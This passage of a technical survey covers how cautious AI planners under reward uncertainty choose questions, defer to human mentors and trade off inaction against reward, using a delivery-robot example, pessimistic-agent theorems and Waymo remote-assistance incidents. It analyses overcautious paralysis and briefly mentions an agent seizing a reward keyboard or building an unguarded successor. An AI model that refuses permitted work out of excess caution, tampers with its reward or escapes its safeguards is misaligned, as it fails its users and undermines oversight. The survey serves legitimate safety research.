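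If H10 is true, the Familiar route earns 2. If it is false, the New route's lowest value is +1, under H9, and it earns 10 under H1 to H8. The expected value is therefore 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.3. If the robot asks about H9 instead, it takes the New route for +1 after a "yes". After a "no", it takes the Familiar route for +2, because H10 still blocks the New route. The expected value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.9.

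The worst-case rule gives the two questions the same score, although one is worth more than four times as much as the other. A builder using this rule to select questions would need another way to choose between them.

The rule can also stop the robot from asking. If a question carries a penalty equivalent to 2 units of reward, the guaranteed value of asking falls to −1 and the robot stays silent at the depot, even though asking about H10 would gain 6.3 on average. Counting later trips helps because one answer could guide a hundred deliveries, which would raise the guaranteed total to 100 minus the penalty.

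### Information, value and regret

Many methods choose the question with the largest expected information gain, which is the expected reduction in the posterior's entropy. By this measure, the robot should ask whether the true hypothesis is among H1 to H5, because that splits the list in half and yields 1 bit, while asking about H10 yields only 0.47 bits. But a "no" would leave both H9 and H10 on the list, so the robot would stay at the depot half the time and earn 5.0 on average instead of 8.3.

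Uncertainty is a poor guide if no answer would change the agent's behaviour. *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating for Cost-Aware Language-Model Guidance in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a state with very noisy rewards where every plausible model favours the same action. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, instead calculate how much a question q improves the decision:

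VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(after answer y) − V(now)

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and V is the expected reward of the plan that the agent would choose. The agent asks the question with the largest value of information minus cost, and acts once no question's value exceeds its cost. Dong and colleagues tested this method with language-model agents on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

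For a delivery robot that maximises expected reward, asking about H10 is worth 8.3 − 6.1 = 2.2. Asking about H9 is worth nothing, because the robot would take the New route after either answer. If the robot follows the worst-case rule, the same formula gives 8.3 for asking about H10 and 1.9 for asking about H9. A cautious agent can therefore gain more from a good question than an agent that would have acted without asking.

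Regret, the difference between a plan's value and that of the best plan under the same hypothesis, also distinguishes the two questions without using probabilities. The largest regret is 10 for Stay, 8 for the Familiar route and 22 for the New route, so without asking a question, the robot can keep its regret to at most 8 by taking the Familiar route. Asking about H9 leaves this limit at 8, while asking about H10 reduces it to 0 because the robot then takes the best route whatever the answer.

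In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, Regan and Boutilier (2009) use regret to choose which reward to ask about. Their agent knows an upper and a lower bound for the reward of each action in each state. It asks whether one of these rewards is at least the midpoint of its range, so either answer halves the range. The agent first finds the policy with the smallest maximum regret and the rival policy that causes that regret. For each state and action, it then multiplies the width of the reward's range by how often either policy takes that action in that state, and asks about the reward with the largest product.

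On 20 random problems, each with 50 unknown rewards (10 states and 5 actions), this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. It had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50, though proving this took longer. Halving the widest range each time reduced the total width of the ranges to 15.6 percent of its original value. The regret-based method reduced it only to 67.8 percent but found good policies sooner, because most of the remaining uncertainty did not matter to the choice of policy.

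Regan and Boutilier also tried using the worst-case rule to choose both policies and questions. The regret-based method soon achieved a higher guaranteed value than this version, even though the worst-case rule is designed to maximise guaranteed value. In a larger problem about allocating computing resources, with 900 state-action pairs, the regret-based method asked about 12 percent of the pairs, while the worst-case version asked about 68 percent. These results assume correct answers, and computing regret takes longer, but the results support the conclusion from the delivery example. A builder can keep the worst-case rule for choosing actions and use regret or the value of information to choose questions.

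An agent also needs to know when to stop asking. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) has the robot estimate, for each state, how much its best-guess policy might lose compared with the optimal one. The robot asks about the state where a high quantile of this loss is greatest, and stops asking once that quantile falls below a safety threshold.

### Asking while planning cautiously

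*Active Inverse Reward Design* replaces a single written reward with a series of choices. In its example, Alice would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. Her written reward leads to the right flight in training but contains no penalty for overnight flights. The agent then offers her two candidate reward functions, one that leads to a $6 overnight flight and one that leads to an $8 daytime flight. Alice chooses the second, which reveals the missing penalty. The method selects queries by information gain. In simulation, as few as five small queries, even chosen at random, led to better behaviour in new environments than the original Inverse Reward Design method. But the agent plans for the mean reward, so the method offers no protection while the agent is still learning.

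Liampas added that protection and let the agent ask about environments it encounters in use. The method groups these environments into batches and selects a query of five candidate reward functions for each batch. For every environment in the batch, the person picks the candidate that produces the best behaviour there. Each answer updates the posterior, which carries over to the next batch.

Meanwhile, the agent plans cautiously from a sample of the posterior. Liampas compared four settings, all applied separately to each state:

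- the mean reward minus the variance
- the mean reward minus 100 times the variance
- the lowest of 10 sampled rewards
- the lowest of 100 sampled rewards

On 12-by-12 grids, subtracting the variance once gave the best balance between reward and certainty, and reached optimal behaviour soonest. Early on, this planner took very safe routes and got much less reward than a planner that maximised the mean. The gap closed abruptly at about the time the mean planner became optimal. By then, the posterior was concentrated almost entirely on one reward function. When nearly all the samples agree, the variance is close to zero and the lowest reward is close to the mean, so caution no longer reduces the reward.

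Before that point, the robot stayed near its starting cell in the example routes under both of the stricter settings, the lowest of 100 samples and a penalty of 100 times the variance. This is the "blindness to success" that Liampas observed, but so severe that the robot ignores its goal. A large variance penalty could even make an agent choose a harmful action because its outcome is certain. For instance, an action worth −5 under every hypothesis has no variance, so it scores −5 with any penalty. The delivery robot's Familiar route has a variance of 0.81, so it scores 1.7 − 100 × 0.81 = −79.3 with the largest penalty. If the robot couldn't stand still, it would choose the harmful action. The worst-case rule would choose the Familiar route, which loses at most 1.

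With five environments per batch and five queries for each batch, the agent identified the true reward function after six queries, which took 30 answers because the person answers separately for each environment. With ten environments per batch, it needed one query and ten answers. When the agent asked about a single environment, its behaviour was close to optimal after about 50 queries, but it never fully identified the reward. When each batch introduced features that earlier batches lacked, the agent needed about 40 answers. Liampas also tried collecting one answer for a whole batch, but the posterior did not converge.

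These experiments suggest that caution and questions work well together, because caution limits the damage until the answers arrive. But the answers came from a program that knew the true reward, and the true reward was always among the candidates. A real person would have to compare five behaviours in each environment, and might never give enough reliable answers to eliminate the loss.

### When no acceptable plan is known

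Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has to turn off a switch without making any change its user would mind. The robot knows it may change some features of the building and must leave others alone, but it is unsure about the rest, such as the cleanliness of a carpet or the position of a door. It treats every unknown feature as forbidden until the user permits the change, much as the veto condition forbids a plan until every hypothesis favours it.

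Standing still would satisfy this rule, so Zhang and colleagues also require the robot to reach its goal. The robot asks the user about one feature at a time until it finds a permitted route or proves that none exists. If none exists, it stops and tells the user. Stopping then follows from the user's answers rather than the robot's uncertainty, so it would not be excessive caution.

The order of the questions affects how many the agent needs to ask. Suppose two routes cross different carpets but pass through the same closed door. The user permits opening the door with probability 0.5 and dirtying each carpet with probability 0.6. If the agent asks first about the feature most likely to be permitted, it starts with a carpet and needs 2.24 questions on average. Starting with the door takes 1.7, because a refusal rules out both routes. In simulations with up to 14 carpets, Zhang and colleagues'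 methods came close to the smallest possible average number of questions, with far less computation than finding the exact optimum.

If the robot already has a safe route, it can ask whether a better one is acceptable. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, let the robot interrupt its user once to ask about a limited number of features. The robot first discards features that no optimal route would change, whatever the user permitted, then chooses the query with the smallest maximum regret. If the designer ruled out H9, the delivery robot's Familiar route would be safe, so it could keep using that route and ask only about the New route.

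### Questions people cannot answer well

Zhang and colleagues assume that the user understands every feature the robot asks about. This assumption is least likely to hold for novel features, where the planner most needs help. The hypothetical situations used by Reddy and colleagues could include lava that was missing from training, but only if the model that generates them can depict it. Even then, a person who has never seen the surface may not know whether it would damage the robot or the parcel.

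An agent should therefore accept "I don't know" as an answer and leave the relevant hypotheses in place. Regan and Boutilier suggest treating "I'm not sure" as indifference, which narrows the possible reward to a small interval around the value in the question. This makes sense if the person knows the outcome well and finds the two options about equally good. But if the person doesn't know enough to judge, narrowing the interval would remove uncertainty that the agent should keep.

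People also overlook things they could judge if they paid attention. Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee may guide it carefully around a laptop but forget about its distance from people. Merker and colleagues detect such neglected features from the demonstrations and adjust the prior. The new prior preserves what the demonstrations showed about well-covered features, is flat for neglected ones, and is concentrated near zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. Queries chosen for information gain then focus on the neglected features, and the robot explains to the person what to pay attention to. In simulation, the adjusted prior did up to 30.8 percent better than the standard method when there were few queries. In a study with real users, the prior and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both worked better than using either alone.

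A flat prior on neglected features would make a worst-case planner more cautious until the person answers, which is appropriate. The treatment of irrelevant features is riskier, because if the language model mislabels a hazard as irrelevant, the prior will lead the robot to ignore it, and the robot will probably not ask about it either.

### Wrong answers

Suppose a person answers the question about H10 incorrectly 10 percent of the time. After a "no", the probability of H10 falls from 10 to 1.2 percent, but H10 stays on the list and the exact worst-case rule still selects Stay. A planner that drops hypotheses below 1 percent would drop H10 only after a second "no", which lowers its probability to 0.14 percent. This calculation assumes that errors in the two answers are independent, but someone who misunderstood the question the first time would probably make the same mistake again.

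The planner can also evaluate asking and acting as a single plan: ask about H10, take the New route after "no" and the Familiar route after "yes". If the person answers incorrectly with probability e, this plan has an average value of

- 10 − 8e under H1 to H8
- 1 − 2e under H9
- 2 − 22e under H10

All three are positive if e is below 1/11, or about 9 percent, so the plan satisfies the veto condition. However, a robot that replans after a "no" would still have H10 on its list and would stay at the depot. The builder must either commit the robot to its response before it asks or let it drop improbable hypotheses. Committing is risky because the robot loses 20 if H10 is true and the person wrongly answers "no".

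In simulations, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that noisy answers increased both the number of queries needed and the relative advantage of choosing them carefully. Careful selection could not make up for an unsuitable reward model. A linear model stopped improving while it still mispredicted more than 10 percent of preferences, but a more flexible model kept improving.

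### The cost of human attention

Answering a question takes time the person could spend on something else, including another agent's question. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person, who is only available intermittently. An agent that lacks information can search records, ask the person, or do work that does not depend on the answer. The agents never act on a guess, so they resemble strict worst-case planners.

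Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do may be better off asking sooner, because it can do that work while it waits for an answer. A delivery robot could similarly ask about a route while it is still loading parcels. They also prove that no ranking of questions based on each task alone is always optimal. In one example, the person should answer the question about task A before the one about task B, but this order reverses once a third task joins the queue.

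An agent deciding whether to ask a question should therefore weigh the delay that asking causes for others. If two agents can only wait for the same person, who is available in half of all periods, the agent served second waits two extra periods on average. Wang and colleagues built a policy that accounts for these delays. In simulations, its average cost was 18 to 31 percent lower than that of three simple rules, such as always asking or searching once before asking. The model assumes that every answer is correct, so it leaves out the effort of checking doubtful ones.

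Agents built on language models may ask for help too often even when the penalty for asking is explicit. In *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models multiple-choice questions and the option of consulting an expert. A correct answer earned 1 point. At the highest penalty, a model lost at least 1.5 points for consulting the expert, so it scored worse with a correct expert answer than with its own wrong answer. The models still consulted the expert on 20.8 to 94.1 percent of trials. Several asked more often when there was a small penalty than when there was none.

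The seven models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. But in a wider test of 46 models from nine developers, 16 still asked for help more than half the time at the highest cost.

In a separate task, You and colleagues left the answers unchanged but used an external rule to choose between the model's answer and the expert's by comparing their expected scores. This raised scores by 0.18 to 0.27 points per question over the models' own choices. If an agent talks to people through a language model, its builder could likewise have the planner calculate whether a question is worth asking and use the language model only to word it.

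## Deferring to a mentor when every action looks bad

A mentor chooses the plan for the agent, unlike a person who only answers its queries. If the delivery robot can hand the wheel to a human driver, the delivery can still be made when the robot refuses to leave the depot. Each trip the driver makes also gives the robot evidence that it would never have gathered by standing still. But the builder then has to worry about how often the robot calls the driver and how good the driver is.

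### The pessimistic agent

Michael K. Cohen (michaelcohen) and Marcus Hutter published an agent in 2020 whose decision rule includes handing control to a mentor. The agent's hypotheses are world-models, each of which assigns probabilities to the next observation and reward, given the history so far and the next action. All rewards lie between 0 and 1. The agent observes a reward at every step, so its uncertainty is mostly about the rewards for things nobody has tried.

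At each step the agent does the following:

1. It updates its posterior over world-models with Bayes' rule.
2. It takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds β. This number, between 0 and 1, sets how pessimistic the agent is.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest value over those models is highest. That lowest value is the pessimistic value, Y = max over π of ( min over ν of V_ν(π) ), where V_ν(π) is the discounted future reward of policy π in world-model ν, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
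4. It draws one world-model from its posterior and one model of the mentor from a second posterior, which it has built from the mentor's past choices. It then calculates X, the value of acting like that mentor in that world.
5. It defers if X > Y + Z, where Z is a random positive number, for example one spread evenly between 0 and 2. It also defers whenever Y = 0, which Cohen and Hutter call the zero condition.

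An agent using the share β selects hypotheses only by their probability, whereas a quantile or a tail average also depends on how well a plan does under each hypothesis. If H10 had a probability of 1 percent and the other nine hypotheses 11 percent each, an agent with β = 0.95 would leave H10 out, however large the loss under it, while an agent with β = 0.995 would include it.

The zero condition covers the case where every action looks bad. If Y is 0, every policy earns nothing, forever, under at least one of the models the agent considers. All plans then tie, so the agent defers to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter require the true rewards to stay above some small positive number, so the agent never receives a reward of zero, though it still considers one possible. The requirement ensures that the agent defers for this reason only finitely often.

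### A handover at the depot

If the delivery example is rescaled so that −20 becomes 0 and +10 becomes 1, staying is worth 0.667 under every hypothesis. With β = 0.95, all ten hypotheses count, and the pessimistic value is 0.667, which the robot gets by staying. The zero condition does not apply, because the robot has an option it regards as safe.

The robot will still call the mentor occasionally. Suppose it treats each morning as a separate decision and is sure the mentor would take the Familiar route. Under nine of the ten hypotheses, that route is worth 0.733, which is 0.067 more than staying. Z falls below 0.067 about 3.3 percent of the time, so the robot defers on 3 percent of mornings, or roughly once a month. If it expected the mentor to take the New route, it would defer on 13.5 percent of mornings, or about once a week.

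One call can be enough, because the mentor's first trip on the Familiar route shows whether H9 is true, and either way the robot then has a route it can take alone. The weakness is that parcels go undelivered for a month before the call. The builder can shorten the wait by choosing a Z that is usually close to zero. The robot would call at once if staying could also earn 0 under some hypothesis and the Familiar route could earn 0 under another, because the zero condition would then apply.

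### Why the agent respects precedent

A list of ten hypotheses is too short to contain the models behind Cohen and Hutter's main safety result. They define an event as any set of histories that end in an action, such as "the robot has just driven onto the new surface". They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has never happened, even if its designers never thought of that event.

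Let μ be the true world and E the event. The proof uses a model μ_E, which matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward from then on.

1. The agent's class of models contains μ_E. Cohen and Hutter use every world-model that a computer can run within a chosen limit on time and memory. Adding a check for E to the program for μ produces another program within the limit, provided that E is easy enough to check.
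2. Until E happens, μ and μ_E make identical predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. The probability of μ_E therefore remains a fixed multiple, c_E, of the probability of μ.
3. The models that the agent leaves out have a total probability below 1 − β. If μ_E has a higher probability than that, it must be among the models considered.
4. A policy whose next action causes E earns nothing under μ_E, so its lowest value is 0. If some other policy has a lowest value above 0, the agent prefers it. Otherwise the zero condition applies and the mentor chooses.

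The argument fails only if an unlucky run of observations makes the true world look so improbable that μ_E drops out at step 3. Write w(μ) for the prior probability of the true world and w(μ | h) for its probability after history h. When μ is true, the quantity 1/w(μ | h) is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value equals its current value. Doob's inequality limits the chance that such a quantity ever reaches c times its starting value to 1/c. Setting c = c_E·w(μ)/(1 − β) gives

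P(the agent never causes E for the first time) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(c_E·w(μ))

The product c_E·w(μ) is the prior probability of μ_E. Suppose it is 0.01 and the builder accepts a 5 percent chance of failure. Then 1 − β can be at most 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so β must be at least 0.9995. Even at β = 0.99, the bound for this event is zero, so it guarantees nothing.

A prior of 0.01 is also high. Work in this area often halves a model's prior weight for each extra bit in its program. If μ_E took 50 bits, about six characters of text, its prior would be about 9 × 10⁻¹⁶. A 5 percent chance of failure would then require β to be within about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ of 1. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act for a long time first, so that the agent already assigns the true world a high probability when it starts work. This increases w(μ) but cannot change c_E, because the evidence never distinguishes the two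 models. Complicated events still require a β extremely close to 1.

The theorem covers only the action that completes the event E. In a post about the agent, Cohen notes that "taking an action that will probably cause E later" is also an event, but that it may be harder to compute than E and so fall outside the class of events the theorem protects against.

### The same model blocks good news

The proof does not require E to be harmful. If E is "the robot has just driven onto the new surface", then μ_E is a world that gives no reward after the first crossing, whether the surface is lava, gold or a useful short cut. A sufficiently pessimistic robot leaves that crossing to the mentor, even if the evidence strongly favours H1 to H8.

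The protection cannot be selective either. Whether step 3 fails depends only on how low the probability of the true world ever falls. If it stays high enough to protect against one event, it also protects against every event with an equal or larger c_E. The builder therefore bans a whole level of simplicity, including harmless and valuable events. This ban is broader than the veto condition on a short list of reward hypotheses, where a new plan can pass if no hypothesis on the list counts against it.

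The mentor can lift the ban by taking the action first. If the driver crosses the new surface and the reward stays positive, the agent can discard the model that predicted zero. But other models remain, such as one in which the second crossing ends all reward. Ebtekar and Cohen's later agent, described below, comes with a formula for how many demonstrations may be needed to lift the ban.

### Performance in the long run

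Cohen and Hutter prove that if the agent's models include the true world and the mentor's policy, then with probability 1 the value of the agent's own policy eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, up to a gap that shrinks to zero. Under the same assumptions, the probability of deferring also tends to zero. The agent keeps deferring as long as the mentor might do much better, and each time it learns more about what the mentor does and how much reward the mentor gets. Once the gap has closed, the agent has little reason to defer.

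Both results are asymptotic, so they don't limit how long the agent may take to become competent or independent. Cohen and Hutter explain that ordinary regret bounds are impossible in such general environments because of traps, which are mistakes that no later action can repair.

The agent is also intractable except with very simple classes of models, because it must compare policies across an enormous number of possible worlds. Cohen suggests approximating the minimum with an adversary, a second program that receives the agent's plan and searches for a simple world-model that fits the past but in which the plan does badly. He adds that researchers may never find an approximation that keeps the safety results.

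### Would a safe agent ever act?

Rohin Shah's objection that the agent might always defer builds on Cohen's doubt about whether the agent would be useful at safe levels of β. In a comment on the post, Shah compared pessimism with impact measures, which penalise an agent for changing the world too much. Neither method takes account of what people value, and Shah thought it unclear whether any such method could be safe enough to rule out every catastrophe and still useful enough to replace other AI techniques.

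Taken literally, "always" conflicts with the result that the probability of deferring tends to zero for every β below 1. But an agent that deferred for a thousand years before it began to act would also satisfy that result. The disagreement is about how long the agent depends on the mentor, which an asymptotic theorem cannot determine.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a pessimistic agent can still exploit patterns its mentor misses. They suggest, hesitantly, that people "very often" fail to use regularities that are 99 percent likely to be real on the evidence available to them. An agent with β = 0.99 should be able to use those regularities. They also prove a simple case in which a mentor picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only 1/2. For any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

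This reply shows that pessimism does not reduce the agent to a copy of its mentor. However, the argument uses β = 0.99, which is far below the values that the safety bound requires and came with no guarantee in the worked case above. Few everyday regularities are certain to one part in 10¹⁷. The reply's argument for usefulness and the theorem's safety guarantee therefore apply to agents with different values of β.

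Cohen answers this informally with the example of an agent that has two explanations of its reward. Either the reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, or it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain keyboard. An ordinary reward-maximiser might try to seize the keyboard, but a pessimistic agent that considers both explanations will not, because seizing it would leave the operators unsatisfied. Cohen expects this to work at much lower values of β than the theorem requires. That is plausible, since a model in which satisfied people give reward should be far more probable than one in which reward stops after some arbitrary event. But pessimism at these values protects only against harms that a fairly probable model already predicts.

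### A successor with faster learning

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) replaces the worst-case rule with a large imaginary penalty. True rewards still lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows a reward as low as −L, so an agent used to good rewards believes it risks a large loss for a small gain when it tries something new. The agent maximises expected reward and calls a mentor when its best policy has an expected value of −1 or less. With L = 1,000, it does so whenever it sees at least a 0.2 percent chance of being stuck at −L from then on.

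The safety result no longer depends on the prior probability of the true world. If K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event E, the agent never causes E before a mentor does, provided that

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a fixed constant. Each extra bit of complexity doubles the L required. The price is more frequent handovers. The expected number of steps on which the penalty triggers a handover is at most

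(L/(1 − γ)) · ln(1/w(μ))

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, a 50-bit description of the true world and L = 1,000, the limit is about 350,000 steps. Protecting against events that take ten more bits to describe raises it to about 350 million. These are upper limits, and the real numbers could be far lower, but they show how quickly the guarantee becomes expensive.

The agent also hands control to its mentors at random so that it can learn from them. At step t it starts such a handover with probability t^(−1/3), and the handover lasts ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.9, the mentors still choose nearly a fifth of the actions around step one million, and about 3 percent around step one billion. These handovers let Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, among the first T steps, the number on which the agent does noticeably worse than its best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3).

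Another of their formulas shows how many demonstrations a new action may need. The agent can cause E for the nth time only if

n · (log₂(n + 1))² > L · 2^(−K(E) − C)

If L is 100 times the minimum for that event, n must be at least 10. The mentors would have to drive the New route nine times before the robot could take it alone.

Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent cannot distinguish good novelties from bad ones. Achievements beyond every mentor's ability are also novelties, so the agent cannot reach those that are simple enough to describe. This narrows the earlier reply to Shah. A pessimistic agent can outperform its mentor by choosing better among familiar actions, as in the coin example. The delivery robot might learn which of two known roads is faster in the rain, but it would not try a new one.

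### When an agent can stop asking

The theories so far rely on Bayesian inference over a huge class of worlds. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop that requirement and ask when any agent can become independent of its mentor. In their model, the agent receives an input in each round and either acts or asks the mentor for help. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these probabilities is the chance of surviving all T rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities and learns only by seeing what the mentor does when asked.

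Their negative result is that for any agent that asks the mentor in a vanishing share of rounds, there are situations in which the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent's chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 1 as T grows.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and advice about one section gives no information about the next. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the wrong action carries a risk of at most 1 in 20,000. An agent that has asked about only a few sections guesses wrong about half the time. Each mistake adds little risk, but together they reduce the agent's chance of survival to about four in a million.

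Both the danger and the rate of asking can tend to zero under further conditions:

- Local generalisation: an action that the mentor takes in one situation is almost as safe as the right action in a similar one, with a difference at most proportional to the distance between them.
- A known, learnable class of policies: the agent knows a set of policies that includes the mentor's, and the set is simple enough to learn. One sufficient condition is a finite Littlestone dimension, a measure of how many mistakes a learner can be forced to make. Another is a finite VC dimension, which measures how many patterns of choices the policies can produce, combined with inputs that do not concentrate too heavily on a few cases.

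The negative result holds even with local generalisation, so it is essential to restrict the mentor's policy, which rules out a mentor whose choices change arbitrarily from one section to the next.

The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and lowers the weights of those that disagree with the mentor. It usually follows a policy drawn according to these weights. It asks the mentor for help at random times, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input in which the mentor took the proposed action. The random questions keep the number of mistakes low, and the questions about unfamiliar inputs limit how dangerous each mistake is.

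### Irreversible worlds

In that model, the agent only has to survive. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result to an agent that must also earn reward in a world where some actions permanently rule out some future outcomes. The agent has no resets and may never see the same state twice. The paper gives the example of a choice between two unlabelled actions, one of which leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. An agent alone cannot tell which is which before choosing, but it can find out by asking a mentor once.

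Under similar conditions, they prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and the rate at which it asks for help both tend to zero. The key step shows that an algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe about as well as the mentor also reaches similar states, and therefore earns similar reward. The mentor need not be optimal, but the result does not guarantee that the agent will outperform the mentor, which Cohen and Hutter had hoped for.

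The rates depend heavily on n, the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the share of steps on which the agent asks falls as T^(−1/(2n+2)). After a million steps, this share is about 3 percent with one dimension but 53 percent with ten. With ten dimensions, reducing the share to 10 percent would take 10²² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely sublinear when n is large, and suggest that data collected beforehand could reduce the agent's need to ask.

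They also assume that the agent can measure perfectly how similar two states are. A robot that mistook lava for dirt, as could happen in the classifier condition of Lavaland, would not ask the mentor for help, because the ground would look familiar.

### What the mentor must know

A mentor needs less knowledge than a person who answers questions about the reward. Someone answering a query about H10 has to know what crossing the new surface would be worth. A mentor who takes over only needs to know one safe action, as Ebtekar and Cohen point out, and does not have to recognise every dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter similarly prefer deferring to a mentor over having a supervisor watch and intervene. A supervisor may not notice that an elaborate plan leads to disaster, even if they would never carry it out themselves.

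The mentor must meet a much higher standard of reliability. Plaut and colleagues recommend a mentor who is almost always safe over the whole period, and suggest that builders may do better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. A mentor who avoids catastrophe in 99.99 percent of decisions has only a 37 percent chance of making 10,000 decisions without one, and an agent that matches this mentor perfectly would have the same chance.

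The mentor must also be able to act safely from wherever the agent has stopped. A driver who always avoids flooded roads may not know how to get out of one. Ebtekar and Cohen leave open how well mentors can cope with situations that other policies have created. They add that if an agent had built a successor without its own safeguards, a mentor who took over from the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

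With several mentors, their agent learns to match the best of those it consults often enough. But its safety guarantee for an event ends once any mentor causes that event. Adding an adventurous mentor therefore gives the agent more freedom but also makes it less safe.

### When the mentor is slow

The formal models assume that the mentor responds immediately, but a real mentor can be slow when many agents ask for help at once. This happened to Waymo's robotaxis during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person in a remote office to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions on the Saturday of the power cut, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and the resulting delays added to congestion.

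Unfamiliar conditions tend to affect every agent in an area at once, so the average number of requests is a poor guide to how many mentors a fleet needs. Suppose one mentor supervises 100 robots and takes 30 seconds per request. If each robot asks after 100 minutes of work, the mentor is busy about half the time. If a storm makes each robot ask after 10 minutes, the mentor can keep only about 20 of them moving, and the other 80 wait even though they are deferring as designed.

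Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles generally stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure what to do. He called the episode an "operational management failure" and did not think the cars' software had failed. On this view, the number of people on duty is part of the safety design, and a builder should test whether it is enough for a surge in requests.

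### When the mentor is absent

The same power cut disrupted mobile phone networks. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns that robotaxis could lose contact with their remote staff, and that an earthquake, flood or fire could leave hundreds of the cars stopped in place.

Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent with no mentor. In each round it can abstain, which earns 0, or commit to a policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Similar inputs have similar rewards, and abstaining reveals nothing about what committing would have earned.

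Liaw and Plaut prove that caution is necessary, since an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee that its average shortfall tends to zero if every input lies at a distance T from anything familiar, where T is the number of rounds. Committing might then earn 1 each time, or it might lose an amount proportional to T. An agent that never commits may give up T units of reward, while an agent that commits even once to find out may lose about as much in a single round. They conclude that the agent, which has no mentor, has no choice but to abstain every time, so paralysis is the correct response here.

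Results are better when some inputs are only slightly unfamiliar. The algorithm commits within a trusted region around what the agent knows, unless evidence already shows that committing there is harmful. For a fixed distribution of inputs, its average shortfall tends to zero, but this guarantee weakens rapidly as the number of dimensions grows.

All of this assumes that abstaining is safe. Stopping in a junction during an emergency does not have a value of 0, so a builder who expects the mentor to be unreachable at times needs a better fallback than stopping. A car might pull over at the next safe place, and the delivery robot might return to the depot. The agent should choose its fallback before it loses contact, while it can still ask the mentor whether the choice is acceptable.

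### When the mentor is wrong

On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the vehicle was a school bus with active signals. The assistant replied "No", according to the US National Transportation Safety Board, and the car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended. There was no crash, but the car had been right to stop, and asking for help made it less safe.

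A mistake like this can have lasting effects on an agent that respects precedent, because Cohen and Hutter's theorem protects against an event only until it first happens. If a mentor causes a dangerous event and, by luck, nothing bad follows, the agent keeps receiving positive rewards, and the model that predicted zero reward loses all its probability. The agent may then repeat the event without asking the mentor.

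In Ebtekar and Cohen's version, a large L means the agent needs several precedents before it acts alone, which gives people time to notice a mentor's error. But if the mentor misunderstands the situation in the same way each time, the extra demonstrations only repeat the mistake. A builder can reduce this risk by having a second person review any handover that leads to something new before the agent treats it as a precedent. The review takes time, but it can happen after the handover, so it doesn't delay the vehicle.

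## Testing whether the caution is excessive

A robot that stays at the depot may be avoiding a real danger or wasting the day, and its behavior looks the same in either case. To tell which, a builder has to know how much reward the rejected plans would have earned. The builder can find this out in a simulator by writing the true reward and hiding it from the planner.

### Three planners on the same tasks

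The basic test runs three planners on the same tasks. One knows the true reward, another maximises the mean over the reward hypotheses, and the last follows the worst-case rule. They should share the same map, starting point and list of plans, so that they differ only in how they treat the reward. For each task, the builder records:

- value lost: how much more the planner that knows the true reward earns
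- harm: how far the result falls below that of doing nothing, if it does
- inaction: whether the planner chose the null action

The table applies this to the delivery example, treating each of the ten hypotheses as true in turn. It also includes a planner that uses the tail average over the worst 20 percent.

| Planner | Mean value | Value lost | Mean harm | Null action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 8.3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
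| Mean reward (New route) | 6.1 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0% |
| Tail average (Familiar route) | 1.7 | 6.6 | 0.1 | 0% |
| Worst case (Stay) | 0 | 8.3 | 0 | 100% |

Compared with taking the New route, staying prevents 2.0 units of harm per task and gives up 8.1 units of gain. Staying is worthwhile only if the builder counts a unit of harm as more than about four units of gain. Compared with the Familiar route, staying prevents 0.1 units of harm and gives up 1.8 units of gain, so harm would have to count more than 18 times as much as gain. A builder who sets this weight before the test can say whether the caution is excessive. For example, a weight of five would justify refusing the New route but not the Familiar route.

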